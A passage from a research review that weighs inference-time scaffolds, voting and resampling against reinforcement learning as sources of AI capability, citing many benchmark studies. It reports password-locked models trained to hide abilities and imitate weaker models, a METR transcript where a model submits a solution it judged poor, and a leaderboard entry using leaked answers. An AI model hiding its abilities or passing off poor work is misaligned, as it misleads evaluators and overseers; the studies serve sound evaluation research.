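If P is the chance of getting each step right, the chance of completing s steps is P^s. With an error rate of 1 in 1,000 and no voting, an agent has practically no chance of completing the puzzle. Requiring the winning answer to lead by two votes raises that chance to 35%, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. The necessary lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the total cost rises only a little faster than the length of the task. Asking for several moves per call would cost far more, because long answers rarely match exactly.

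MAKER also throws away any answer that is too long or in the wrong format, without trying to repair it. The error rate was around 1 in 1,000 for short answers but about 1 in 10 for answers longer than roughly 700 tokens. Discarding these answers mattered most at the few moves where the model tended to make the same mistake repeatedly.

MAKER got all 1,048,575 moves right when an answer needed a three-vote lead to win. One move took 18 rounds of voting. The model was gpt-4.1-mini, which is small and has no reasoning training. Meyerson and colleagues chose it because they projected that more advanced models would cost far more for the same reliability.

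The experiment shows that a model's error rate does not by itself limit the length of the tasks a system can complete. But the puzzle was unusually well suited to the method. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish insight (working out a strategy) from execution, and they tested only execution. Every prompt contained the strategy, whereas finding one is much of the work in research.

The position of the discs also contains everything needed to choose the next move. The state of a research project is harder to write down, since it includes half-formed suspicions about why an experiment failed. Two good proposals for the next experiment will also almost never have the same wording, so MAKER could not count them as votes for the same answer. Code has the same problem. *DIANOIA* (2026) reports that voting among five answers raised the score on one programming benchmark by only two percentage points,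 because correct programs can be written differently.

Meyerson and colleagues consider it an open question whether some important problems have no suitable decomposition, or none that a computer could feasibly find. In a preliminary experiment on multiplying large numbers, they had some agents propose ways to split the problem and others vote on the proposals. The results were promising, though long multiplication also has a well-known procedure.

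*Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) proposes a way to examine such limits on other tasks. Researchers would define the stages of a task, measure how well a model does each one separately, and use the results to predict how often it should complete the whole task. They would then compare that prediction with the model's actual success rate in uninterrupted runs. Any difference would show that the long task involves something the separate stages miss, such as recovering from an earlier mistake.

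### Compute-equivalent gain

The idea that inexpensive additions can greatly improve a finished model predates today's research agents. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., December 2023) reviewed post-training enhancements, including tools, prompts, scaffolds, methods for choosing among solutions, and better data for fine-tuning.

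To compare improvements on different benchmarks, they introduced the compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score with an enhancement, and a model without it would need training compute C′ to reach the same score, the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C. A gain of 10 means that the enhancement raises the score on that benchmark as much as training with ten times the compute would.

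| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | Inference cost relative to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one language benchmark, lower on others | 5 to 50 times |
| Step-by-step reasoning (chain of thought) | Over 9 on many benchmarks | 10 times |
| A verifier choosing among 100 solutions | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | 200 times |
| An agent scaffold called LATS | Over 10 on a programming benchmark | About 80 times |
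| Fine-tuning to use tools such as a calculator | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | Unchanged |

Most of the enhancements had a gain above 5. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and many of their figures are lower bounds based on other papers' results. They had little confidence in any single estimate but thought the overall picture was informative. They also warned that an enhancement usually helps in one area, while more training compute helps in many. Several enhancements involved fine-tuning, typically at less than 1% of the cost of the original training, so the estimates cover more than inference-time methods.

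In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* applied the measure to newer models. It estimated that early reasoning models had a gain of about 10 over their predecessors on mathematics and science questions, with a plausible range from 1 to 100. Epoch AI attributed roughly half the gain from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet to reasoning training and half to longer thinking. Ord's analysis of the same two models attributed a larger share to longer thinking, so the split evidently depends on how it is measured.

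Ord also compared two plots of how scores rise with computation. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* recounts that 100 times more inference raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At those rates, matching the gain from inference would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Epoch AI doubts that the comparison is strong evidence, because the plots have few data points and no numbers on the horizontal axis, and better algorithms could make reinforcement learning more efficient. None of these estimates comes from long research projects.

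### The need for a verifier

A correct attempt is useful only if the scaffold can identify it. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) points out that the verifiers available for programming and reasoning are often imperfect. Unit tests (small automatic checks of a program) and judging models sometimes accept wrong answers, and more attempts mean more chances for this to happen.

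Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula. Let a be the probability that an attempt is correct and the verifier accepts it, and s the probability that the verifier accepts it at all. If the system submits a random accepted attempt, its chance of success after k attempts is

S = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^k)

S cannot exceed a/s, the share of accepted answers that are correct, however large k becomes. In the earlier example, with p = 0.05 and k = 32, suppose the verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. The system succeeds 32% of the time, although 81% of tasks have a correct attempt. Further attempts add almost nothing. If the verifier accepted only 1% of wrong answers, the system would succeed 69% of the time.

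Real verifiers can leave a gap at least as large. Iyengar used published data from the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which made 10,000 attempts at each of 128 mathematics problems. At least one attempt was correct on 98% of the problems, but the most common answer was correct on only about 43%. Wrong answers from better models can be harder to catch because they are more plausible. On HumanEval, a programming benchmark, the original tests accepted 1.5% of wrong programs from the weak model Vicuna-7B and 31% of those from GPT-4o.

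Models can gain much more from repeated attempts when they are told whether each answer is correct. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute let models submit answers repeatedly to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Further submissions raised the success rate by 25.2 percentage points with this feedback and by 9.3 points without it. Even the smaller gain is generous, because a run counted as successful if any of its answers was correct, even if the model later changed it. The feedback made no significant difference on three of the other four benchmarks.

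Supporters of elicitation can reply that many research tasks, such as proving theorems or speeding up the fine-tuning script, have good verifiers. For these tasks, as Brown and colleagues note, more correct attempts lead directly to better results. Reinforcement learning also needs a verifier, so a shortage of them limits both approaches. Training still has one advantage, because it needs the verifier only while the model learns, and the model may then apply what it has learned to tasks without one.

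### Shared blind spots

The formula for pass@k treats attempts as independent, but models often fail repeatedly on the same problems, as GPT-5 did on METR's tasks. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved Iyengar's mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem had been equally hard, it would have solved 96% of them at least once in ten attempts. It actually solved 61%, because it almost never solved 44 of the problems.

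Adding a different model helps only modestly. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Google's Gemma-7B mostly failed on the same mathematics problems. If their failures had been independent, combining the two would have added 5 percentage points, but it added only 1.6. Judging models also share mistakes. On another set of mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers were marked correct by at least six of eight judging models.

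Step-by-step voting has the same weakness. Pushkin and Abbé (2026) showed this in *LEAD* with a puzzle called Checkers Jumping, where the player has to swap two groups of n pieces, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. As in the million-step experiment, the models had the strategy, made one move per call and voted on each move. OpenAI's o4-mini solved the 143-move version 76% of the time and the 168-move version 16% of the time. It never solved the 195-move version.

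With voting, GPT-5.2 always solved the puzzle with 14 pieces on each side and never the one with 15, yet it solved the one with 16 in 96% of runs. The failures came from a few positions where the model chose a wrong move more than half the time, and the puzzle's length mattered less. Voting makes errors more likely in such positions. If the correct move has a 40% chance on each vote and the other votes all go to one wrong move, requiring a lead of three votes reduces the correct move's chance of winning to 23%.

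Pushkin and Abbé's remedy also works at inference time. When the first votes disagree, their system has the model play out eight moves from the current position and from the one before it, then votes on the results. Looking ahead can reveal that a move that looks good leads to trouble. With this change, o4-mini solved the 195-move version 76% of the time, and GPT-5.2 solved the 15-piece version every time. But if the first votes all agree on a wrong move, the system accepts it without looking ahead. The difficult positions differed from model to model, so Pushkin and Abbé suggest combining models might help.

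### Scaffolds on models already trained as agents

Nearly all recent scaffolds run on models already trained as agents, so their success may depend on that training. Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, found that strong recent models did at least as well in one long session with simple tools as in four elaborate harnesses for machine-learning engineering. The smaller Gemma 4 31B seemed to do better with one of the harnesses, though the difference was within the margin of error. They concluded that training as a coding agent can replace hand-designed scaffolding.

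Outside memory does not always help either. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) compared ten models on long tasks with and without a memory scaffold. None did better with it, and six did worse. In a 2025 article listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Anson Ho and Jean-Stanislas Denain predicted that teams of agents built from clever prompts would not last, and that developers would train agents to work together instead. Denain also co-authored the 2023 paper on post-training enhancements.

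These findings weaken the case for elaborate scaffolds more than the case for inference-time methods in general. Brilliantov and colleagues found that the largest gain came from letting the model read files and run code itself, which is also a scaffold change. The trained models then searched on their own during the run, trying ideas and refining the better ones.

Training may also be able to build only part of a scaffold's benefit into a model. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) reports experiments that trained student models to imitate a teacher working inside a scaffold. Students of the same size as the teacher never quite matched it, although larger students, longer reasoning and simpler scaffolds narrowed or closed the gap. The paper's mathematical explanation is that a model that writes only a short chain of reasoning can perform a limited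 range of computations in one answer. A scaffold that calls the model repeatedly can carry out searches outside that range, under a standard assumption in complexity theory. Longer reasoning also uses more computation at inference time, so the result suggests that some tasks need this extra computation, whether a scaffold or the model organizes it.

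## Whether the ability is already in the model

Reinforcement learning usually makes a model more likely to succeed on its first attempt. The training may teach the model to solve problems it could not solve before, or it may only make the model do reliably what it already did occasionally, which researchers call sharpening. If all the gain is sharpening, supporters of elicitation are right about where the ability comes from, because a good enough search at inference time could have found the same answers without the training.

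### Comparing models over many attempts

Researchers usually test whether an ability was already in the base model by comparing the model before and after reinforcement learning on the same problems, while raising the number of attempts, k. Suppose the base model solves a problem on 2% of attempts and the trained model on 60%. The trained model is far ahead with one attempt, but with 256 attempts the base model has a 99.4% chance of at least one success. If the base model's true success rate is zero, extra attempts never help it. The gap in pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts, therefore closes as k grows if training only sharpened an existing ability, and stays open if training added a new one.

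In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran this test on Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models and on versions that other groups had trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics. They repeated it for programming and for mathematics problems with pictures, using starting models that already had some fine-tuning. They gave both versions of each model the same prompt, without worked examples.

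The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark within tens or hundreds of attempts. On a mathematics set called Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. Two trained models known for strong results on a hard mathematics competition also started well ahead of their base models but fell behind with more attempts.

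A model can reach a correct number through faulty reasoning, and more attempts give it more chances to do so. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to grade-school math problems that a model solved on fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model solved 25 such problems, 24 of them with sound reasoning at least once. The trained model also solved 25, 23 of them with sound reasoning at least once. The programming results followed the same pattern, and a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests for a programming problem.

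In the paper's own training run, success on the first attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% on the training problems, while pass@256 fell. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's answers, although this check covered only two problems. By contrast, a model distilled from the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, had a higher pass@k than its base model at every k.

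These results suggest that reinforcement learning leaves much of the base model's potential unused. Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms, and with each, the trained model's first-attempt score stayed more than 40 percentage points below the base model's pass@256. The base model is still less useful than a trained one, since someone has to find the correct answer among hundreds.

Base-model developers now use pass@k for a similar reason. The technical report *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) states that several recent base models can sometimes, though rarely, solve difficult tasks without examples in the prompt. It found pass@k especially informative after a reasoning stage in training, so a recent base model may already have been trained on some of what reinforcement learning is supposed to add.

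### Longer and better-aimed training

The best-known reply is ProRL, a 2025 paper by Mingjie Liu and colleagues. According to *CoScale-RL* (2026), ProRL claims that reinforcement learning can extend what a model can solve if training continues long enough. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that ProRL combines more training steps with a broad mix of tasks and periodic resets of the reference model, an earlier copy that limits how far the model can drift during training.

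*What Broke & Why* also describes a test of a standard training recipe on 30 problems. With 64 attempts per problem, the base model solved 20 and the trained model solved 19, including none of the ten that the base model had failed to solve. The team therefore cancelled a longer run, but it had not tried ProRL's recipe and considered ProRL's claim still open.

*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) suggests that both sides may be right about different stages of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Early training mostly reinforces solutions the model already favours, which can narrow the range of solutions it produces, while prolonged training explores more and can widen that range. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) is more cautious, although four of its authors also worked on ProRL. It found that current methods can make a model's existing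 successes more reliable while the model loses other correct solutions.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains how a model could learn to solve new problems while its overall pass@256 falls. The model typically makes eight attempts at each training problem. If it succeeds on even one in eight, its chance of success in 256 attempts is already practically 100%. More training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it makes the model's answers less varied, and the model can lose solutions to other problems.

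In one experiment, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model was trained for 20 passes through its training problems. Between the fifth pass and the last, its first-attempt score on two hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while its pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The model learned early in training to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

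This undercuts the inference that a falling curve means "nothing new". But 256 failures don't prove that an ability was absent either. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row, so some of the "new" solutions may have been rare old ones. And as Yue and colleagues acknowledge, even random text would contain the right answer given astronomically many attempts. The test is therefore informative only for a stated number of attempts that is practical to run.

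### Sharpening without training

If reinforcement learning mainly sharpens, it should be possible to sharpen a base model directly. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this by raising the probability of each complete answer to a power, usually the fourth. With the fourth power, an answer twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

Models already have a temperature setting that favours likely text when set low, but it acts on one token at a time and ignores where each choice leads. Suppose opening A has a 40% probability and leads to a single answer, while opening B has a 60% probability and leads to three answers of 20% each. Squaring the probabilities of the openings, as a temperature of 0.5 does, favours B by 0.36 to 0.16. Squaring the probabilities of the complete answers favours A, which leads to the most likely answer, by 0.16 to a combined 0.12 for B's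 three answers.

Nobody can list every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximate the result. Their program has the model write a block of 192 tokens. It then picks a random point in the text so far, has the model rewrite everything after that point, and randomly keeps the old or the new version, with odds that depend on the probability the base model assigns to each. After ten of these rewrites, the program moves on to the next block. It uses no verifier and leaves the weights unchanged.

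The comparison was with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that scores each attempt against the others on the same problem. The GRPO model had trained on mathematics only. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the results with one final answer per problem were:

| Method | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
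| Base model, low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Base model, power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| After GRPO | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Changing the temperature alone closed two-thirds of the base model's gap to GRPO in mathematics. Part of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning in such comparisons therefore comes from running the base model at a temperature that lowers its scores. Power sampling also kept the variety of the base model's outputs, so its scores continued to rise with more attempts while GRPO's levelled off.

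GRPO was sometimes a weak baseline. On a third model, Phi-3.5-mini, it lowered the programming score from 21.3% to 13.4%. Power sampling also works only where the base model assigns higher probability to correct answers than to wrong ones, which is more likely for textbook mathematics than for a new research idea. For answers of about 680 tokens, it used about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, and this multiple grows in proportion to length. With the same settings, a trajectory of 100,000 tokens would require about 1,300 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

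### Password-locked models

People who test models for dangerous abilities face the same uncertainty, because a model that fails a test may lack the ability or merely not show it. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. The researchers therefore knew that each model had the ability even when it didn't show it. They then tried to bring out the hidden ability without the password.

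In programming and mathematics, fine-tuning on a single good solution was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, possibly because a one-letter answer carries so little information. Fine-tuning on one group of problems also unlocked performance on others, and could even unlock abilities hidden behind a different password.

Poor examples worked less well. With solutions from a weaker model, Llama 7B, the locked models outperformed Llama 7B but did not reach their full ability, however many solutions the researchers used. When the researchers had no good examples but could score the model's attempts, reinforcement learning still recovered most of the performance, as long as the examples it started from were not too poor.

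The locked models had only about 7 billion parameters, and the researchers had hidden the abilities on purpose. A skill could be much harder to bring out if the model has never put the parts of that skill together. Greenblatt and colleagues also point out that fine-tuning doesn't estimate how much tools or a scaffold would add.

### Between training and elicitation

Light fine-tuning is training in the sense that it changes the weights. But a single solution to a programming exercise can't contain enough information to teach programming. If fine-tuning on one improves a model's results on hundreds of other exercises, the model must already have been able to program.

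Greenblatt and colleagues make a similar distinction for prompts. They define a model as having an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, where a reasonable prompt is one that doesn't supply the ability itself. For example, the prompt can ask the model to translate like a professional, but it can't include a French–English dictionary. This definition leaves out abilities that only fine-tuning can bring out. One could extend it by asking whether the fine-tuning examples contain the skill, but they contain gradually more of it as their number grows from one to a million, and there is no obvious cutoff.

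Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, offer a case that fits both descriptions. GRPO compares a model's attempts at a problem with one another, so the model learns nothing from problems on which every attempt fails, and these are the problems it most needs to learn. To address this, they repeated a two-step process three times: they fine-tuned the model on a teacher model's worked solutions to 20 problems at or just beyond its limit, then applied GRPO to a larger set.

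Across five models, average pass@256 rose 9.8 percentage points above the starting models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Sixty solutions are too few to teach mathematics, which suggests that the models already had most of what they needed. But the solutions came from outside the models, and half were for problems that the model had not solved in 256 attempts.

Something similar happens with agents. In *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), the small model Qwen3-8B performed so poorly in a terminal scaffold that agentic reinforcement learning helped only after fine-tuning on example runs. Fine-tuning on a modest number of examples made a better starting point for reinforcement learning than fine-tuning on a large number, and using both methods worked better than using either alone.

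A small amount of training can also improve a model that is already a capable agent. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) gave the coding model Kimi K2.7 Code one pass of reinforcement learning over 1,700 tasks, training only a small add-on and leaving the model's trillion original parameters unchanged. The model then completed 5 of 20 projects in SWE-Marathon, up from 1. The projects are complete software systems that experts estimate would take up to 400 hours to build, and none of the training tasks was that long.

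On another benchmark, the original model's failed runs were mostly near-misses, and half of them passed at least 86% of the tests for the requested features. Mehta and colleagues concluded that the model already had most of the knowledge and had learned "a way of finishing work". They work for Surge AI, which built the training tasks. Their sample of 20 projects was small, and each model had only one attempt at each, so the original model might have completed some of the same projects with more attempts.

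What this kind of improvement is called matters less for a safety test. If a few examples or a short training run can bring out a dangerous ability, anyone who can fine-tune the model can do the same, and a test that uses only prompts will miss it.

### The same test on agents

Most of the evidence on sharpening comes from problems with a single answer. The distinction between sharpening an ability and creating one is harder to apply to long tasks. Suppose a model chooses a workable action 90% of the time at each of 100 steps and can't recover from a bad one. It finishes the task about once in 38,000 attempts. If training raises the 90% to 99%, the model finishes 37% of the time. The training has only made good actions more common, and the original model would usually have chosen them too. But nobody can pay for 38,000 attempts at a project that takes days, so in practice the ability to finish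 the project is new.

Yue and colleagues suggested that repeated interaction with an environment might let reinforcement learning exceed the limit they had found. Two studies from 2026 tested this by varying the number of attempts and the number of turns an agent could take in each attempt.

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, used a 7-billion-parameter model with a search tool. They trained one copy by reinforcement learning and another by imitation of example runs, on the same 200 questions. The table gives the number of problems, out of 100 of each type, that each version solved at least once in 64 attempts:

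| Type of problem | Starting model | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no search tool | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 |

On the dependent searches, the starting model scored 36.3% with one attempt, against 33.5% for the model trained by reinforcement learning. The trained model overtook it at about four attempts and its lead then grew, the reverse of what Yue and colleagues had seen. Zhai and colleagues call this a genuine expansion of ability.

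The numbers are too small to support strong conclusions. The reinforcement learning model gained five problems and lost one, and six coin tosses would split at least that unevenly 22% of the time. The imitation model gained five problems in mathematics, which its training didn't cover. Its weakness on dependent searches is better supported, since it missed nine problems that the reinforcement learning model solved and solved only one that the reinforcement learning model missed. The example runs followed a fixed template, and after imitating them the model tried far fewer different searches.

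Zhai and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning mostly shifted the model towards strategies it already used. On the five newly solved problems, the starting model had typically found the first piece of information but failed to use it properly in the next search. Training therefore seems to have sharpened the model's existing behaviour at each step, while giving it a new ability over the whole task.

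Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, provide broader evidence. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on several tasks and gave them up to 128 attempts. The trained models stayed ahead as attempts increased, including on Terminal-Bench, a set of realistic command-line jobs. Their lead depended on having enough turns, however. With eight attempts, the smaller model had these success rates before and after GRPO:

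| Task and full turn limit | Quarter of the turns: before | Quarter of the turns: after | All turns: before | All turns: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing a grid with hazards (70) | 30.3% | 28.7% | 61.6% | 72.4% |
| Programming with test feedback (10) | 34.0% | 29.2% | 48.3% | 59.0% |
| Calling software tools (24) | 3.0% | 2.5% | 26.4% | 30.2% |
| Database queries (10) | 23.1% | 23.1% | 33.5% | 46.0% |

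To find out why, Zhu and colleagues put both versions in identical situations and compared their next actions. The trained model chose the better action in only 46.8% of programming situations and 42.8% of grid situations. When they inserted a mistake just before the action, those figures rose to 67.3% and 65.7%. After such a mistake, the trained model solved the programming task 38.5% of the time and the original model 22.9%. Training had mainly taught the model to recover from errors, which takes extra turns. Varying the turn limit during training removed most of the weakness in short runs.

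The original model also assigned nearly as high a probability to the trained model's individual actions as to its own, but it was far less likely to produce one of that model's successful runs from start to finish. This fits the 100-step example, although the original model might have succeeded in other ways.

These results support training a model as an agent, and in particular the argument that practice on its own mistakes teaches it to recover from them. They provide little evidence about whether the training tasks must be long, because no run exceeded 70 turns and the models were trained and tested on tasks of similar length. The original models also ran in a plain loop, and the only help they got was repeated attempts. A scaffold that checked each step might have helped them recover from some of the same mistakes, but neither study gave them one.

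## What scaffolds and extra compute add to a fixed model

Before measuring a model's time horizon, METR uses its development set of tasks to choose a scaffold that suits the model, so its published horizons already include some elicitation. The remaining dispute is over how much more a better scaffold or a larger budget would add to the same model.

### METR's scaffold comparisons

In January 2026, METR announced that it had moved its tests from Vivaria, a platform it had built itself, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. The agents' scaffolds and prompts changed somewhat with the move. METR compared five models on the same tasks on both platforms, with these 50% horizons in minutes (confidence intervals in brackets):

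| Model | Vivaria | Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 (4.2–18.1) | 6.0 (2.8–12.4) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (29–94) | 59 (27–114) |
| o3 | 94 (49–171) | 78 (39–150) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 (56–247) | 164 (71–437) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (104–1,285) | 270 (106–1,258) |

The intervals overlap almost completely, but they overstate the uncertainty of this comparison because they include variation from the choice of tasks, and both platforms used the same tasks. When METR compared scores task by task, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better on Vivaria, and the other three models showed no significant difference. On the newer suite of tasks, o3's gap disappeared (116 minutes on Vivaria, 119 on Inspect).

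Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 34% longer on Inspect. Horizons grow that much in only about eight weeks at the 131-day doubling time that METR measured for models since 2023.

Anthropic and OpenAI have put a lot of work into their own coding scaffolds, Claude Code and Codex, so some readers suspected that METR's general-purpose scaffolds were limiting the models' performance. METR tested this in *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026).

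METR's simpler scaffold, ReAct, is a loop in which the model takes an action, receives the result and takes another. Its other scaffold, Triframe, calls the model many times before each action. One call suggests a strategy, several propose actions, and several more rate the proposals. Triframe then runs the top-rated action. Codex is a simple loop with a better file editor, and Claude Code is a loop that can start helper agents. Both come with long prompts that include instructions to keep a to-do list.

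METR compared scaffolds by repeatedly resampling its results and recalculating the time horizons. With Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples. With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. METR also gave Opus 4.5 in Claude Code 32 million tokens instead of 8 million, and its horizon barely changed.

The transcripts suggest why the companies' scaffolds had no advantage. People mostly use these scaffolds interactively, and GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering more help, although no user was present. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code wrote a four-step plan, identified its solution as poor at the fourth step, and submitted it anyway. METR thought that small changes to the prompts might help moderately. It also tested GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, which might use the Codex scaffold better, but METR doubted that switching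 models would more than double the horizon.

All four scaffolds let the model run commands, read the output and decide what to do next. METR's results suggest that extra structure beyond this adds little for these two models on these tasks. They don't show what a scaffold built for one kind of problem could add.

### The value of acting on results

Taking away the basic loop makes a much larger difference, at least for older models. In *From Reproduction to Replication*, Kim, Wilf and colleagues (2025) removed functions from the code of four published machine-learning papers. An agent had to rewrite the missing code, run the experiments and get results within 5% of the original code's.

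On tasks with one function missing, GPT-4o succeeded 8.3% of the time in a scaffold with a fixed series of steps and 35.3% when it could choose its own actions. The same change raised the success rate of o3-mini, a reasoning model, only from 27.8% to 33.3%. Much of the benefit came from debugging, because the first attempt crashed 69.4% of the time and an agent in the fixed scaffold could not fix it.

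Kim and colleagues also varied the amount of compute. In the fixed scaffold, letting o3-mini reason for longer raised its success rate from 8.3% to a peak of 27.8%, after which more reasoning did not help. When the agent could choose its actions, allowing more actions raised the rate to about 38.9% before it levelled off. With five attempts and a perfect verifier, GPT-4o's success rate would have risen from 35.3% to 48.2%, but the model achieved only part of this gain when it judged its own attempts.

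Models still mostly failed at longer tasks. GPT-4o succeeded only 8.5% of the time when two functions were missing, and most models almost never succeeded when five were missing.

### Search policy and operators on MLE-bench

The largest collection of scaffold results comes from *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024), a set of 75 Kaggle contests. An agent earns a medal if its score would have placed it high enough among the human contestants. *ScienceFlow* (2026) calls MLE-bench the de facto test for machine-learning engineering agents.

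Scaffolds such as AIDE, the tree search described earlier, combine several design choices, so a better score doesn't show which choice was responsible. In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), a team mostly at Meta, separate two of them. The search policy determines which earlier program the agent works on next, and the operators are the actions it can take, such as drafting, debugging or improving a program.

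AIDE's policy is greedy, so it normally improves the best program so far. Toledo and colleagues tried replacing it with two policies that explore more. Monte Carlo tree search sometimes returns to less promising programs, and evolutionary search keeps a population of programs and combines them. Neither did noticeably better than the greedy policy when the agents kept AIDE's operators.

Toledo and colleagues then rewrote the operators. They prompted the model for simple solutions at first and more complex ones later. When the model was improving a program, they showed it only other attempts to improve the same program, which encouraged it to try something different. When it was debugging, they showed it the whole chain of earlier repairs so that it wouldn't keep undoing and redoing the same fix. The new prompts also encouraged more reasoning, and the model wrote roughly twice as much.

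The table shows how medal rates changed on the 22 easiest contests:

| What changed | What stayed the same | Medal rate before | Medal rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing environment | AIDE with o1-preview | 35.2% | 45.9% |
| Operators | Greedy search with DeepSeek-R1 | 39.8% | 45.5% |
| Search policy (greedy to Monte Carlo) | New operators with DeepSeek-R1 | 45.5% | About 47% |

Better operators helped more than a better search policy, but part of the operators' benefit may come from the extra reasoning. The biggest gain came from the computing environment, which Toledo and colleagues attribute to their more reliable software. But they also gave each agent an H200 processor, far more powerful than the A10 in MLE-bench's recommended set-up. Hardware may therefore explain some of the difference between published scaffolds.

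Differences on the full set of contests are larger. These are the lowest and highest medal rates on the *MLE-Bench* leaderboard for several models, with the running time held equal:

| Model and running time | Lowest-scoring scaffold | Highest-scoring scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 24 hours | MLAB, 1.6% | AIDE, 8.6% |
| o1-preview, 24 hours | AIDE, 17.1% | R&D-Agent, 22.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 12 hours | ML-Master, 29.3% | InternAgent, 36.4% |
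| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 24 hours | Famou-Agent, 43.6% | Famou-Agent 2.0, 59.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 24 hours | Leeroo, 50.7% | PiEvolve, 61.3% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro in the best scaffold beat the newer Gemini 3 Pro in a weaker one, even though both Gemini 3 Pro scaffolds also used GPT-5 models for some parts. This is the best evidence here that a scaffold can improve results as much as a new model can. However, the teams could tune their scaffolds to 75 public contests and were not required to use the same number of tokens or attempts. METR's tests came closer to measuring how a scaffold performs on tasks its designers had not prepared for.

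The leaderboard has also become less reliable. In several contests, the supplied files reveal the answers, and the benchmark's maintainers plan a corrected version. As of April 2026, the top entry, Disarray, combined four models and won medals in 77.8% of contests, but its developers acknowledged that it used leaked test answers. The highest score without such a disclosure was 61.3%.

### Harnesses on newer models

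Brilliantov and colleagues saw no benefit from elaborate harnesses on strong recent models. A broader comparison from October 2026 gives a more mixed picture.

*Auto-Research Arena* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a program that trains a small language model. The agents had nine separate goals, such as using the fewest parameters or the least memory, while keeping the trained model's prediction error below a limit. Each search could run up to 100 experiments, with about ten minutes of training per experiment. Chen and colleagues ran six harnesses with both Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, and rated them by how often each beat the others.

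One of the six, Sequential Search, was meant as a simple baseline. It keeps a single program, tries one change at a time and keeps the change if it helps. The table gives each harness's rank, with the average number of experiments it used in brackets:

| Harness | Rank with Opus 5 | Rank with GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| AutoScientists (a team of agents) | 1 (85) | 5 (30) |
| Sequential Search | 2 (88) | 2 (100) |
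| Arbor (a tree of hypotheses) | 3 (54) | 3 (15) |
| GEAR (evolutionary search) | 4 (100) | 1 (100) |
| Beam Search (up to four programs at once) | 5 (97) | 4 (96) |
| Heuresis (an archive of varied programs) | 6 (100) | 6 (87) |

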